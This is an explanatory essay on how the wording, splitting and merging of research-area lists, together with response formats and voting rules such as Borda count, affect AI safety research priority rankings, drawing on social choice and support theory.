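# How the list of research areas shown to experts shapes AI safety priority rankings

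## What a research priority survey asks, and where its list comes in

In a research priority survey, experts judge a list of research topics and the organisers turn those judgments into a ranking. Funders, government agencies and researchers can consult the ranking when deciding where to put money and time. Such exercises exist because resources are scarce. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024) observe in *Ethics and health research priority setting* that medicine always has more valuable projects than anyone can support. Health researchers have developed several formal methods for choosing among them.

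Priority surveys are newer in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate parts of a list of 105 sub-areas. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked projects for protecting AI systems and for defending against attacks that use AI. Agreed agendas serve a similar purpose. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present theirs, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, as a guide for research funding, technical standards and international coordination.

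AI safety does not divide naturally into research areas, so whoever writes a survey's list must decide how to divide it. They choose, for example, whether testing models for dangerous abilities is one topic or six. The same experts might have produced a different ranking from a different list.

### The four parts of a survey

A priority survey consists of a list of research areas, a question about each area, a response format for the experts, and a rule that turns their answers into a ranking. Gekker and colleagues describe all four parts of their survey in unusual detail.

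The researchers began their list with 60 candidate projects drawn from five interviews. Fourteen experts then proposed more at a workshop. After removing duplicates and consolidating the proposals, the researchers had a final list of 68 projects. Each line of such a list is an *item*, which the expert rates, ranks or funds as a unit. Items can differ in breadth. Government support for the security of AI companies appeared on this list as at least three items (background checks for staff, joint public and private investment, and the sharing of intelligence about threats), while all of the response to AI security incidents was a single item.

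This kind of consolidation is routine. In the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative method, which is common in health research, experts suggest research ideas, and someone then removes duplicates and combines related ideas before the scoring starts, as Millum and colleagues describe. Combining related ideas, unlike removing exact duplicates, means deciding how finely to divide the field, and that decision usually gets much less attention than the scoring.

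The question experts then answer determines what the ranking measures. In the AI security exercise, workshop participants judged how important each project was, and seven other experts judged how much effort it would take. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers, sees the group's compiled answers, and answers again. Its 272 experts judged how severe various AI risks are, who is vulnerable and who bears responsibility, but not whether anyone can do much about them. Studying the top-ranked risk could therefore still be a poor use of a research budget.

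The response format in the security exercise was a scale from 1 to 5. The rule was more elaborate. The team first replaced the five possible importance scores with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had read, and averaged the results. It then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

where the "+ 1" stands for the new project that a funder would be adding to those already under way.

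The choice of rule can change the ranking even when the list stays fixed. Suppose ten experts all give one project a 4, while a second project gets five 5s and five 2s. The first project ranks higher on the original scale, by 4.0 to 3.5, but lower after the replacement, by 10 to 50. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* describes exercises that used a much simpler rule, ranking each topic by the number of times people mentioned it. That rule still requires a list, but at a later stage, because someone must decide which mentions count as the same topic.

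### Four ways to redraw a list

Five areas of AI safety research will serve as examples.

- *Interpretability* researchers study the computations inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs.
- *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.
- *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided.
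- *Robustness* research aims to keep a model's behaviour reliable when its input is unusual or when an attacker has designed the input to mislead it.
- *Multi-agent safety* concerns the failures that arise when several AI systems interact.

A survey might list four research areas: interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and robustness. The list is a *partition* of the field if the areas together cover everything the organisers want to rank and no piece of work belongs to more than one of them. Real lists seldom meet that standard. For example, Casper and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A researcher might pursue that goal by examining the model's internal computations, and this work would belong to both evaluations and interpretability.

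*Splitting* replaces one item with several narrower ones. The organisers might divide evaluations into cyber evaluations, biological-weapons evaluations and tests for deception. The list would grow from four items to six but cover the same ground, provided those three make up all of evaluations. *Lumping* combines several items into a broader one. Merging interpretability and scalable oversight into "understanding and supervising models" would shorten the original list to three items.

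*Relabelling* is meant to change an item's name or description but not what it covers. For example, "evaluations" might become "testing for dangerous capabilities". It is hard to keep the coverage the same, since some experts will take the new name to exclude tests of ordinary reliability.

*Adding or omitting* an item changes which research areas the list covers. Survey designers could add multi-agent safety as a fifth item, for example, or remove robustness. An expert who thinks multi-agent safety is the most urgent area cannot express that view on the original list, except by treating it as part of one of the four items.

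Some of these changes can test whether an expert's answers are consistent. An expert who would give $30 million to evaluations as a single area should give the same total when the list splits it into three kinds of evaluation, and only renaming an area should not change its funding. When an area is added or omitted, it is less clear what a consistent expert should do, because the survey now covers a different set of research.

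### Response formats and fixed totals

The response format largely determines how much one item's result depends on the other items in the list. The important property is whether an expert's answers must add up to a fixed total.

| Response format | What an expert does with the four areas | Fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each area from 1 to 5 | None |
| Full ranking | Puts the areas in order, from 1 to 4 | Ranks always add up to 10 |
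| Picking | Chooses the two most important areas | Two choices |
| Dividing a budget or points | Shares out $100 million, or 100 points | The budget |
| Probabilities of rival outcomes | Gives the chance that each area will produce the next major advance | 100%, if the list is a partition |
| Separate probabilities | Gives the chance that each area will produce a major advance within five years | None |
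| Exchange rate | Values progress in each area in units of one common good | None |

*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a comparison of ratings and rankings in survey research, calls data "ipsative" when each person's scores add up to the same constant, so any one score can be worked out from the rest. The paper's main example is a method that the sociologist Melvin Kohn used with parents. From a list of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, a parent picks the three most desirable in a child and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The top quality gets 5 points, the next two get 4 each, the seven in the middle get 3 each, the next two get 2 each and the last gets 1. Every parent's scores therefore add up to 39, however much the parent cares about the qualities as a whole. On a rating scale, the same parent could call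 all 13 extremely important.

An AI safety researcher who thinks all four areas are urgent can honestly rate each of them 5, but a funder can't learn from those ratings how the researcher would order them. A ranking or a budget reveals the order because one area can gain only if another loses. If the organisers add a fifth item to a budget survey, any money for it has to come out of the other four, whereas in a rating survey the other four can keep the same scores.

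Surveys that ask for exchange rates also let respondents value each item independently. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) valued goods such as a new AI journalist, or $1 million for a trusted grantmaker, in units of one additional trained alignment researcher. A longer list of goods would not have forced anyone to lower a value they had already given.

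Analysts can also impose a fixed total after the experts have finished. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, studied a method of decision analysis in which people score the importance of their goals. In one version, they give the least important goal 10 points and score the rest against it, with no upper limit. Analysts then usually rescale the scores to add up to one, which makes each weight depend on all the others. Limiting the length of a published ranking has a similar effect, since a top ten has only ten places even if the experts rated each area independently.

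### Judgment effects and arithmetic effects

A new list can change a ranking in two ways. In a *judgment effect*, experts answer differently because they see a different list. In an *arithmetic effect*, their opinions stay the same, but the ranking changes because the ranking rule now applies to different units.

Suppose an expert divides 100 points among the four areas, giving 30 to evaluations, 28 to interpretability, 24 to scalable oversight and 18 to robustness, so that evaluations rank first. The organisers then split evaluations into three items. If her opinion is unchanged, she might give each of the three 10 points and leave her other scores alone. The three items would then tie for last place purely because of the arithmetic.

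Suppose the longer list leads her to give each kind of evaluation 15 points and cut interpretability to 25, scalable oversight to 18 and robustness to 12. The rise in evaluations' total from 30 points to 45 is a judgment effect. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, modeled this kind of effect on the conjecture that people start with equal weights for all the listed items and then adjust too little. Equal weights would give evaluations 25 points on the four-item list and 50 on the six-item list. Her answer also contains an arithmetic effect in the opposite direction. Each kind of evaluation, at 15 points, ranks below interpretability and scalable oversight, so evaluations no longer rank first even though their total has risen by half.

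Gekker and colleagues report a case in which grouping projects added a new one to the agenda, though no expert had changed a score. After the scoring, the team merged three related projects on sharing information about threats and incidents into one priority area. Two of the three had ranked in the top ten for importance and the other in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. To restore the balance between the two rankings, the team turned to the eleventh project on each. The eleventh for importance, a risk-management framework for AI agents, was already on the agenda for its cost-effectiveness. The eleventh for cost-effectiveness, a scheme of government background checks for staff at AI companies, was added and received its own section in the published agenda. The merger was sensible, and the team disclosed it.

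The distinction has a precedent in decision analysis, where Pöyhönen asked whether distortions in people's weights come from their behaviour or from the procedure. The two call for different evidence. An analyst can study arithmetic effects without new respondents, either by regrouping the items in existing answers and recalculating the ranking, or by showing algebraically that a rule must behave in a certain way. Pöyhönen reports that methods which calculate weights from rank order alone give distorted weights after an item is split, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. The analyst must still assume how an expert's answer for a whole area relates to her answers for its parts. With ratings that relation is often unclear, since an expert who rates evaluations in general at 4 could give cyber evaluations any rating.

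Recalculating the results cannot reveal a judgment effect, because nobody knows how the respondents would have answered if they had seen a different list. The usual test is a split-sample experiment, in which researchers randomly divide a group in half, give each half a different version of the list, and compare the answers. Relabelling gives the cleanest comparison because it leaves the number of items and the rule unchanged, so any systematic difference must come from judgment. Surveying more experts doesn't replace this test, because everyone who sees the same list is open to the same influence.

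Organisers can correct some arithmetic effects after the survey by changing the rule. In the example, they could add the three kinds of evaluation together before ranking, which would restore the consistent expert's 30 points and put evaluations back in first place. Adding up the second expert's points gives 45, but the organisers can't tell from her answers whether 45 or 30 is closer to what she thinks evaluations deserve. To reduce a judgment effect like this, they have to change what experts see or do while answering, for instance by showing them the totals and inviting them to revise.

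## How a new list can change the ranking when no expert changes opinion

When experts divide points or money among research areas, organisers can undo the splitting of an area by adding up what its parts received. This often fails in other response formats, where splitting an area can raise or lower its rank. Whether the rank rises or falls depends on how experts answer, whether they agree about the area's parts, and how noisy the results are. The examples below involve only arithmetic effects.

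### Choosing one or two favourites

Suppose 100 experts each pick the most important research area. Evaluations get 40 votes, interpretability 35 and robustness 25. The organisers then split evaluations into cyber evaluations and tests for deception. If the 40 supporters divide evenly, each new item gets 20 votes. Interpretability now wins with 35 and the two evaluation items share last place, although evaluations as a whole still have the most support.

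If interpretability were also split evenly, robustness would win, because no other item would have more than 20 votes. The same hundred opinions can therefore produce three different winners. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) prove in *Cloning in Elections* that when each voter picks one favourite, any option with at least one supporter can win or tie for first if its rivals are split into enough items and their supporters spread out across those items.

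An area loses most from a split when its supporters disagree about which part matters most. If 36 of the 40 evaluation supporters preferred cyber evaluations, that item would still beat interpretability by one vote.

Adding a candidate can change who wins an election even when no voter changes opinion. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), the economist Nicolaus Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

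Asking for two favourites can reverse the effect. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks consumers to name their two favourite cameras from a list. Sixty percent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest rank Kodak first, Nikon second and Sony third. Nikon wins because everyone names it. If the list contains two similar Sony models instead of one, the Sony supporters will probably name both. Each Sony then has 60% support, and Nikon falls from 100% to 40%.

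A research area with a loyal majority could gain in the same way from a survey in which respondents choose their top two areas. The organisers couldn't correct the result by adding votes together, because the answers no longer show that most respondents would have made Nikon their second choice. Adding does work when each respondent has one vote, because 20 and 20 restore the original 40.

### Ranking with Borda points

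If experts rank all the items, the organisers can turn the rankings into points. Under the Borda count, each expert gives an item one point for every item they rank below it. Sorting items by average rank gives the same order.

Suppose 60 experts prefer area A to area B, and 40 prefer B to A. A wins by 60 points to 40. The organisers then add B2, a similar area to B that every expert ranks just below B.

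| Experts | Their order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B2 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, B2, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| All 100 | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins, although 60 experts still prefer A. All 100 experts give B an extra point for beating B2, but only 60 give A one. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) works through a similar election with 62 voters against 38. It also proves that enough copies of the loser can overturn a Borda lead of any size, provided at least one voter prefers the loser. If only 10 of the 100 experts preferred B, nine extra copies would be enough, and if only one did, it would take 99.

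This boost depends on the experts agreeing that B is better than B2. If half of each group placed B2 above B, B and B2 would get 90 points each and A would win with 120. Elkind and colleagues find that such an even division is the worst case for someone trying to win a Borda election by splitting only their own favourite. Splitting an area therefore loses it votes if experts pick one favourite and disagree about its parts, but gains it points under Borda if they agree about them.

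An area can also lose first place because the organisers split a different area. Elkind and colleagues give an example that fits four experts and four research areas. Three experts rank the areas in the order evaluations, interpretability, scalable oversight, robustness. The fourth ranks robustness first, then interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations. Evaluations lead interpretability by 9 points to 8.

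The organisers now split scalable oversight into three items, and each expert keeps the three together in the old position. Every expert ranked interpretability above scalable oversight, so interpretability gains two points from each and reaches 16. Only three experts ranked evaluations above scalable oversight, so evaluations gain six points and reach 15. The split therefore moves interpretability into first place, even though no expert had scalable oversight in the top two. The order of the three new items within each expert's ranking doesn't affect this result.

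Elkind and colleagues prove that, under Borda, the right splits can make any option win or tie for first, unless every voter prefers the same rival to it. Few items on a contested list of research areas are likely to have a rival that every expert prefers.

### Voting rules that resist clones

Tideman turned his childhood trick into a test that several familiar voting rules fail. Two or more options are *clones* if no voter ranks any other option between them or tied with one of them. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing a clone never changes whether some member of the clone group wins or whether any particular outsider wins.

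| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter picks one option, and the most votes win | No |
| Borda count | The most points win | No |
| Approval voting | Each voter approves any number of options, and the most approvals win | Only if voters see the clones as exactly equal |
| Minimax | The winner is the option that does best in its own worst one-to-one contest | For clones in pairs, but not in larger groups |
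| Alternative vote | The option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes move to each voter's next choice, until one option has a majority | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities in one-to-one contests settle the order, the largest first | Yes, with a suitable way of breaking ties |

In the first example, the alternative vote would have protected evaluations from vote splitting if supporters of each evaluation item had ranked the other second. The two items have the fewest first choices, with 20 each, so one is eliminated and its votes move to the other. The remaining item then has 40 votes, against 35 for interpretability and 25 for robustness, and the count continues as it would have on the shorter list.

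Ranked pairs, which Tideman invented, also works in the Borda example. All 100 experts prefer B to B2, and 60 prefer A to both, so the final order is A, B, B2. Tideman showed only that this rule is almost always independent of clones. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, removed the exceptions by adding a particular tie-breaking rule.

Voting rules that protect against clones can have other flaws. Tideman points out that the alternative vote, which is one such rule, sometimes eliminates an option that would have beaten every other option in a one-to-one comparison. It can even make an option lose because a voter ranked it higher.

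The protection also covers only the winner, whereas a priority survey usually publishes a long ranking. If the top item is split into three clones, the item that used to be second can fall to fourth under any of these rules. Parts of a research area are also rarely true clones. An expert might put cyber evaluations first, interpretability second and tests for deception third. She then ranks the two kinds of evaluation differently, and a good rule should let that difference affect the result.

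A looser requirement is that adding a near-copy changes the scores only slightly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states such a requirement for training language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score used to predict which answers people will prefer. The standard version of this method fails the requirement because near-copies can shift the scores of individual answers. A survey that asked experts to compare research areas in pairs and used the same model could have the same problem.

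### Rating each item separately

Ratings have no fixed total, so interpretability can keep the same mean rating when the list splits evaluations into separate areas. But its position may still change, because it is now ranked against more areas.

Suppose two areas are equally good, and a very large panel would give each a mean rating of 3.8. The organisers list the first area as one item and split the second into six, each of which would also get 3.8 from the large panel. The actual panel is small, so each item's mean has a standard error of 0.5, as it would with four raters if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.

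On average the single item scores 3.8. So does each of the six, but the *best* of the six scores more, because it is usually an item that happened to get generous raters. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem for decision makers who choose whichever option has the highest estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The best of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, the best of six 1.27 and the best of ten 1.54. In the example, therefore,

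expected best of six = 3.8 + 1.27 × 0.5 ≈ 4.43.

The figure is approximate, since real ratings can't go above 5.

The worst of the six falls just as far, to about 3.17. All seven items are equally good and equally noisy, so each has a one in seven chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. An item from the divided area therefore comes first six times out of seven, and last equally often. The area's average position does not improve, but a report that highlights only the top of the ranking will show the items that chance moved up and omit those it moved down.

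Counting how many of an area's items reach the top ten leads to the same problem. On a list of 30 equally good items, an area with six items would get two of the top ten places on average, and an area with one item would get a third of a place. A reader might easily take this as evidence that experts favour the area with six items. More raters would reduce the noise but would not remove the advantage of having more entries. For example, if the true rating of every item in both areas were 4.5 and all other items were lower, the area with six items would fill six of the top seven places.

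*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) demonstrates the noise with a test on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous AI models and a Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into scores. Two identical copies of one model, entered without the site's knowledge, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so a 17-point gap was unremarkable. A developer who could keep the better score and withdraw the other would still have moved up the table.

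The middle of a ranking is especially sensitive to added entries. In simulations for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), entering one extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average on certain leaderboards. Those models had many close competitors, so a small rise in score moved them past several. The very best and very worst models gained little. Research priorities that differ by a tenth of a rating point are probably sensitive in the same way as the closely ranked models.

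The effect is smaller when errors are positively correlated, as they may be when the same generous expert rates all six parts of an area. Ben-Haim's notes include Smith and Winkler's explanation that choosing the highest estimate adds less error when the estimates are too high or too low together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected highest of the six ratings would drop from 4.43 to about 4.25.

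Real differences in quality also reduce the effect, because the top-ranked item is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler later found that a simulation error had made their original numbers for this case wrong, but their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* confirms that the effect shrinks.

Splitting an area can also increase the noise if fewer experts rate each item. Suppose 24 experts know an area well. If all of them rate it as one item, the standard error is about 0.2. If each expert rates only one of six narrower items, four experts rate each item and the standard error rises to 0.5.

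### Multiplying two ratings

Some surveys multiply two ratings, such as importance and tractability (how much progress a given effort would bring). This creates another way that merging research areas can change the ranking.

Suppose a list splits a research area into two parts, and each entry's score is its importance rating multiplied by its tractability rating. Experts rate the first part 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and the second part 2 for importance and 5 for tractability, so each part scores 10. If the organisers merge the parts and the experts give the merged area the average of the old ratings, it scores 3.5 × 3.5, or 12.25. Another area, rated 3.5 for importance and 3.2 for tractability, scores 11.2, so it ranks above both parts when they are listed separately but below the merged area.

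The general rule is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

The covariance measures whether the two ratings rise and fall together. The more important part is the less tractable one, so the covariance is negative (−2.25) and merging raises the score. If one part instead scored 5 on both ratings and the other scored 2 on both, the merged area would still get 12.25. Splitting it would produce items scoring 25 and 4, and the rival would rank between them.

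The same gap can appear inside a single item. If half the experts rate an item 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and the other half rate it 2 and 5, every expert's own product is 10. Multiplying the mean ratings, which are both 3.5, gives 12.25, a higher score than any expert's own product. O'Brien and colleagues calculate their promise score by multiplying means in this way. Broad items seem especially prone to this problem, because one expert may be thinking of the important part while another is thinking of the tractable part.

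Adding the ratings would avoid the discrepancy, since 5 + 2, 2 + 5 and 3.5 + 3.5 all make 7. Addition can also be the right way to combine logarithmic scores. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* describes a method from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation for people who want to do good. The method estimates the value of work on a problem by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). Each step in its scores multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. A five-point agreement scale has no such fixed factor, and nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" stands for 10% more benefit or ten times more.

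### What a consistent expert should answer

The merged score of 12.25 assumed that experts would rate the whole area at the average of its parts. Whether a consistent expert would do so depends on the question.

O'Brien and colleagues measured importance by asking experts how far they agreed that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Solving all of evaluations includes solving cyber evaluations, so it should reduce the risk at least as much. An expert who gives one part a 5 should therefore also give the whole a 5. Rating the whole at 3.5 would imply that solving the whole area does less good than solving one part of it.

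The effect of merging areas on tractability ratings is harder to predict. The second statement was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable advances on the sub-area's challenges. An expert might rate a broad area lower because a fixed sum covers a smaller share of it. But an expert could also count a breakthrough in cyber evaluations as a significant advance in evaluations, and rate the whole area as highly as its most tractable part. The merged area in the earlier example could then score 10 (5 × 2) or 25 (5 × 5), depending on how the expert reads the statement.

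When importance and tractability are measured in actual quantities, the effects of breadth can cancel out. Suppose an area has three parts, and solving them would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, or 4 in total. Suppose also that $10 million would solve a tenth of any one part. Spending it on the first part would reduce the risk by 0.2 points (2 × 10%). The same spending would solve a twentieth of the whole area, which also gives 0.2 points (4 × 5%), because the whole area has twice the importance of the first part and half the tractability.

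This calculation assumes the money goes to the best part. If returns were proportional and the funder spread the money evenly, the reduction would be about 0.13 points, the average for the three parts. So even an expert who reasons quantitatively has to guess how a funder would spend a grant to a broad area.

Five-point ratings don't preserve the balance between importance and tractability. An expert who gave the first part a 5 for importance can't rate the whole area higher. If she lowers tractability from 4 to 3 because the area is larger, the score drops from 20 to 15, even if she believes well-spent money would do as much good in the whole area as in the part.

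Ratings should therefore depend partly on how broad an item is, and this is true outside AI safety too. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures the scale of a problem by the benefit of solving all of it. By that measure, eliminating cancer would count for more than eliminating malaria. If cancer were divided into its many types, some of the rarer ones would fall below malaria, even though the harm from each disease would be the same as before. Similarly, a 4 for all of evaluations and a 4 for one kind of cyber test rate problems of different sizes. Ranking them together mixes the size of an item with the value of working on it.

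Experts may also fail to adjust for how broad an item is. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. AI researchers judging their own field might do better. If they don't, they will rate broad items too low on importance while still marking them down on tractability, and narrow items will rise in the ranking.

These effects make it harder to test whether experts are consistent. An expert can rate a broad area as less tractable than one of its parts without being inconsistent, but she contradicts herself if she rates it as less important than that part. Comparing the means of small panels is a less reliable test. In the earlier example, the highest-rated of six equal parts would score about 4.43 by luck, so a whole area with a mean of 3.8 would look inconsistent even if the experts were consistent.

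### The case for longer lists

A defender of long lists can reply that the best sub-area's high score is only partly luck. Funders pay for particular projects, and projects within an area can differ greatly in value. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes a similar argument about choosing causes. A problem that already gets plenty of attention may have a good solution that hardly anyone is working on, and a list of broad problems would hide it. The essay concedes that solutions are harder to list than problems, because there are more of them and no one has thought of some of them yet.

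How much of a high score is real depends on how far the sub-areas truly differ compared with the noise. Return to the six items with an average of 3.8 and a standard error of 0.5, but now let their true values vary as well. If both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the top-scoring item looks like this on average:

| Standard deviation of true values | Measured score of the top item | Its true value |
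|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| 0.25 | 4.51 | 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 4.70 | 4.25 |

In the last row, half of the top item's lead over the average is real, so a funder who followed the ranking would do clearly better than one who chose a sub-area at random. In the middle row, only a fifth of the lead is real. The measured scores in the two rows are close, so a funder who sees a single high score can't tell which row applies. Estimating the spread of true values requires information about all the items and their errors. Organisers can use the same information to correct the scores.

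This is a good defence of long lists, but it does not justify dividing some areas more finely than others. Suppose interpretability also has six parts whose true values vary by 0.5, but the organisers list it as one item and experts rate it by its typical part, at 3.8. A funder who follows the ranking will choose the top evaluation item, with an average true value of 4.25. Interpretability may have an equally good part that the experts were not asked to rate.

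## Experiments on probability judgments

An expert who sees six kinds of evaluation on a list, instead of one, might also think differently about evaluations. Psychologists first measured judgment effects of this kind with probabilities, because probabilities must add up. If evaluations consist only of cyber evaluations and tests for deception, and the two don't overlap, the chance that the next major advance comes from evaluations is the sum of the chances for the two parts. In a split-sample experiment, researchers can ask one group about the whole and the other about the parts, then add up the second group's answers. A clear gap between that sum and the first group's answer means the description changed people's judgments.

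### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. These are the average answers:

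| Branch | Full tree | First short tree | Second short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

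Cars can still fail from causes left off the diagram, so people who saw a short tree should have moved the probability of those causes into "all other problems". That would have raised the category to 46.8% on the first short tree and 61.1% on the second. They raised it to only 14.0% and 22.7%, and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see.

Experienced car mechanics did about as badly. Fischhoff and his colleagues also split one branch into two, which is the change that matters most for a survey's list. People gave the two branches a larger combined share than others had given the single branch.

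Researchers have offered several explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention. They may assign a missing cause to one of the remaining branches, for example by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. An AI safety expert could make the same assumption about a list from a respected organisation.

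### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned the idea that descriptions matter into a formal theory. It attaches probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

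P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A covers exactly the same possibilities as A₁ and A₂ together. The theory then says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality is the unpacking effect. Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those possibilities more vivid. Under the second inequality, people find more support when they judge each part on its own than when they judge the parts together. Tversky and Koehler had treated those two amounts as equal, but Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) introduced the inequality in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* because people's separate judgments often added up to more than their judgment of "A₁ or A₂".

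Suppose an expert has 40 units of support for the idea that the next major advance in AI safety will come from evaluations, and 60 for it coming from somewhere else. She puts the chance for evaluations at 40%. If the survey names three kinds of evaluation and her support for evaluations rises to 60, her estimate becomes 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. If the survey instead names the rival areas and her support for them rises from 60 to 90, her estimate for evaluations falls to 40 ÷ 130, or 31%.

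Tversky and Koehler tested the theory on causes of death, among other topics. They asked students about a person chosen at random from everyone who dies in the United States in a year. Some students judged the chance that the person had died of natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Others separately judged the chances of heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%. The gap was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

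Doctors make the same kind of error about patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other group's list had three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. This group gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

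In that experiment, each doctor's answers had to add up to 100%. The researchers removed this limit in another experiment, with doctors in Tel Aviv, by asking each doctor about only one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying within a year of leaving it, 55% for surviving between one and ten years, and 69% for surviving longer. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, but the estimates add up to 164%.

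According to support theory, the total was too high because each doctor compared one specific outcome, such as survival beyond ten years, with a vague collection of alternatives and gave those alternatives too little weight. A survey that asks for a separate probability for each risk or research area could inflate its answers in the same way, but those probabilities need not add up to a fixed total, so their sum would not reveal the problem.

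### Examples that lower a judgment

Listing examples of what an event includes does not always make the event seem more likely. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Listing typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, did not make death from disease seem more likely.

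According to the researchers, people who read "disease" already think of the typical cases, so naming them adds little. Atypical examples draw attention to weak cases and away from strong ones, which reduces support. This contradicts the first inequality of support theory, under which unpacking should never reduce support.

The result is relevant to how organisers describe an item as well as how they split it. Suppose an item reads "evaluations, such as tests of whether models leak their instructions". An expert may judge the whole area by that example, even if she would otherwise have thought of tests of whether models help with biological weapons. Listing the examples as separate items is different because she then judges each one separately.

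Another part of support theory has failed in some experiments. The formula implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory that allows for them. The broad finding that descriptions affect judged probabilities is more reliable than any rule about whether a particular description will raise or lower them.

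### Equal shares as a starting point

A description can change people's answers by suggesting how many possibilities there are, even if it reminds them of nothing new. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) demonstrated this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* with two questions about the next week's weather. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

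Someone who knows nothing about the weather might start by giving each possibility an equal probability. This ignorance prior is 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's answers leaned toward the ignorance prior for the wording they were given, an effect called partition dependence.

In the first experiment, 94 people answered questions about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and a share price. When the wording suggested many possibilities, 49% of answers matched the corresponding equal share, compared with 19% when it suggested two.

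The researchers also tested whether the many-way wording simply makes events sound less likely. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so here the many-way wording suggested the higher share, 71% instead of 50%. The average answer was also higher with that wording, at 72% instead of 61%.

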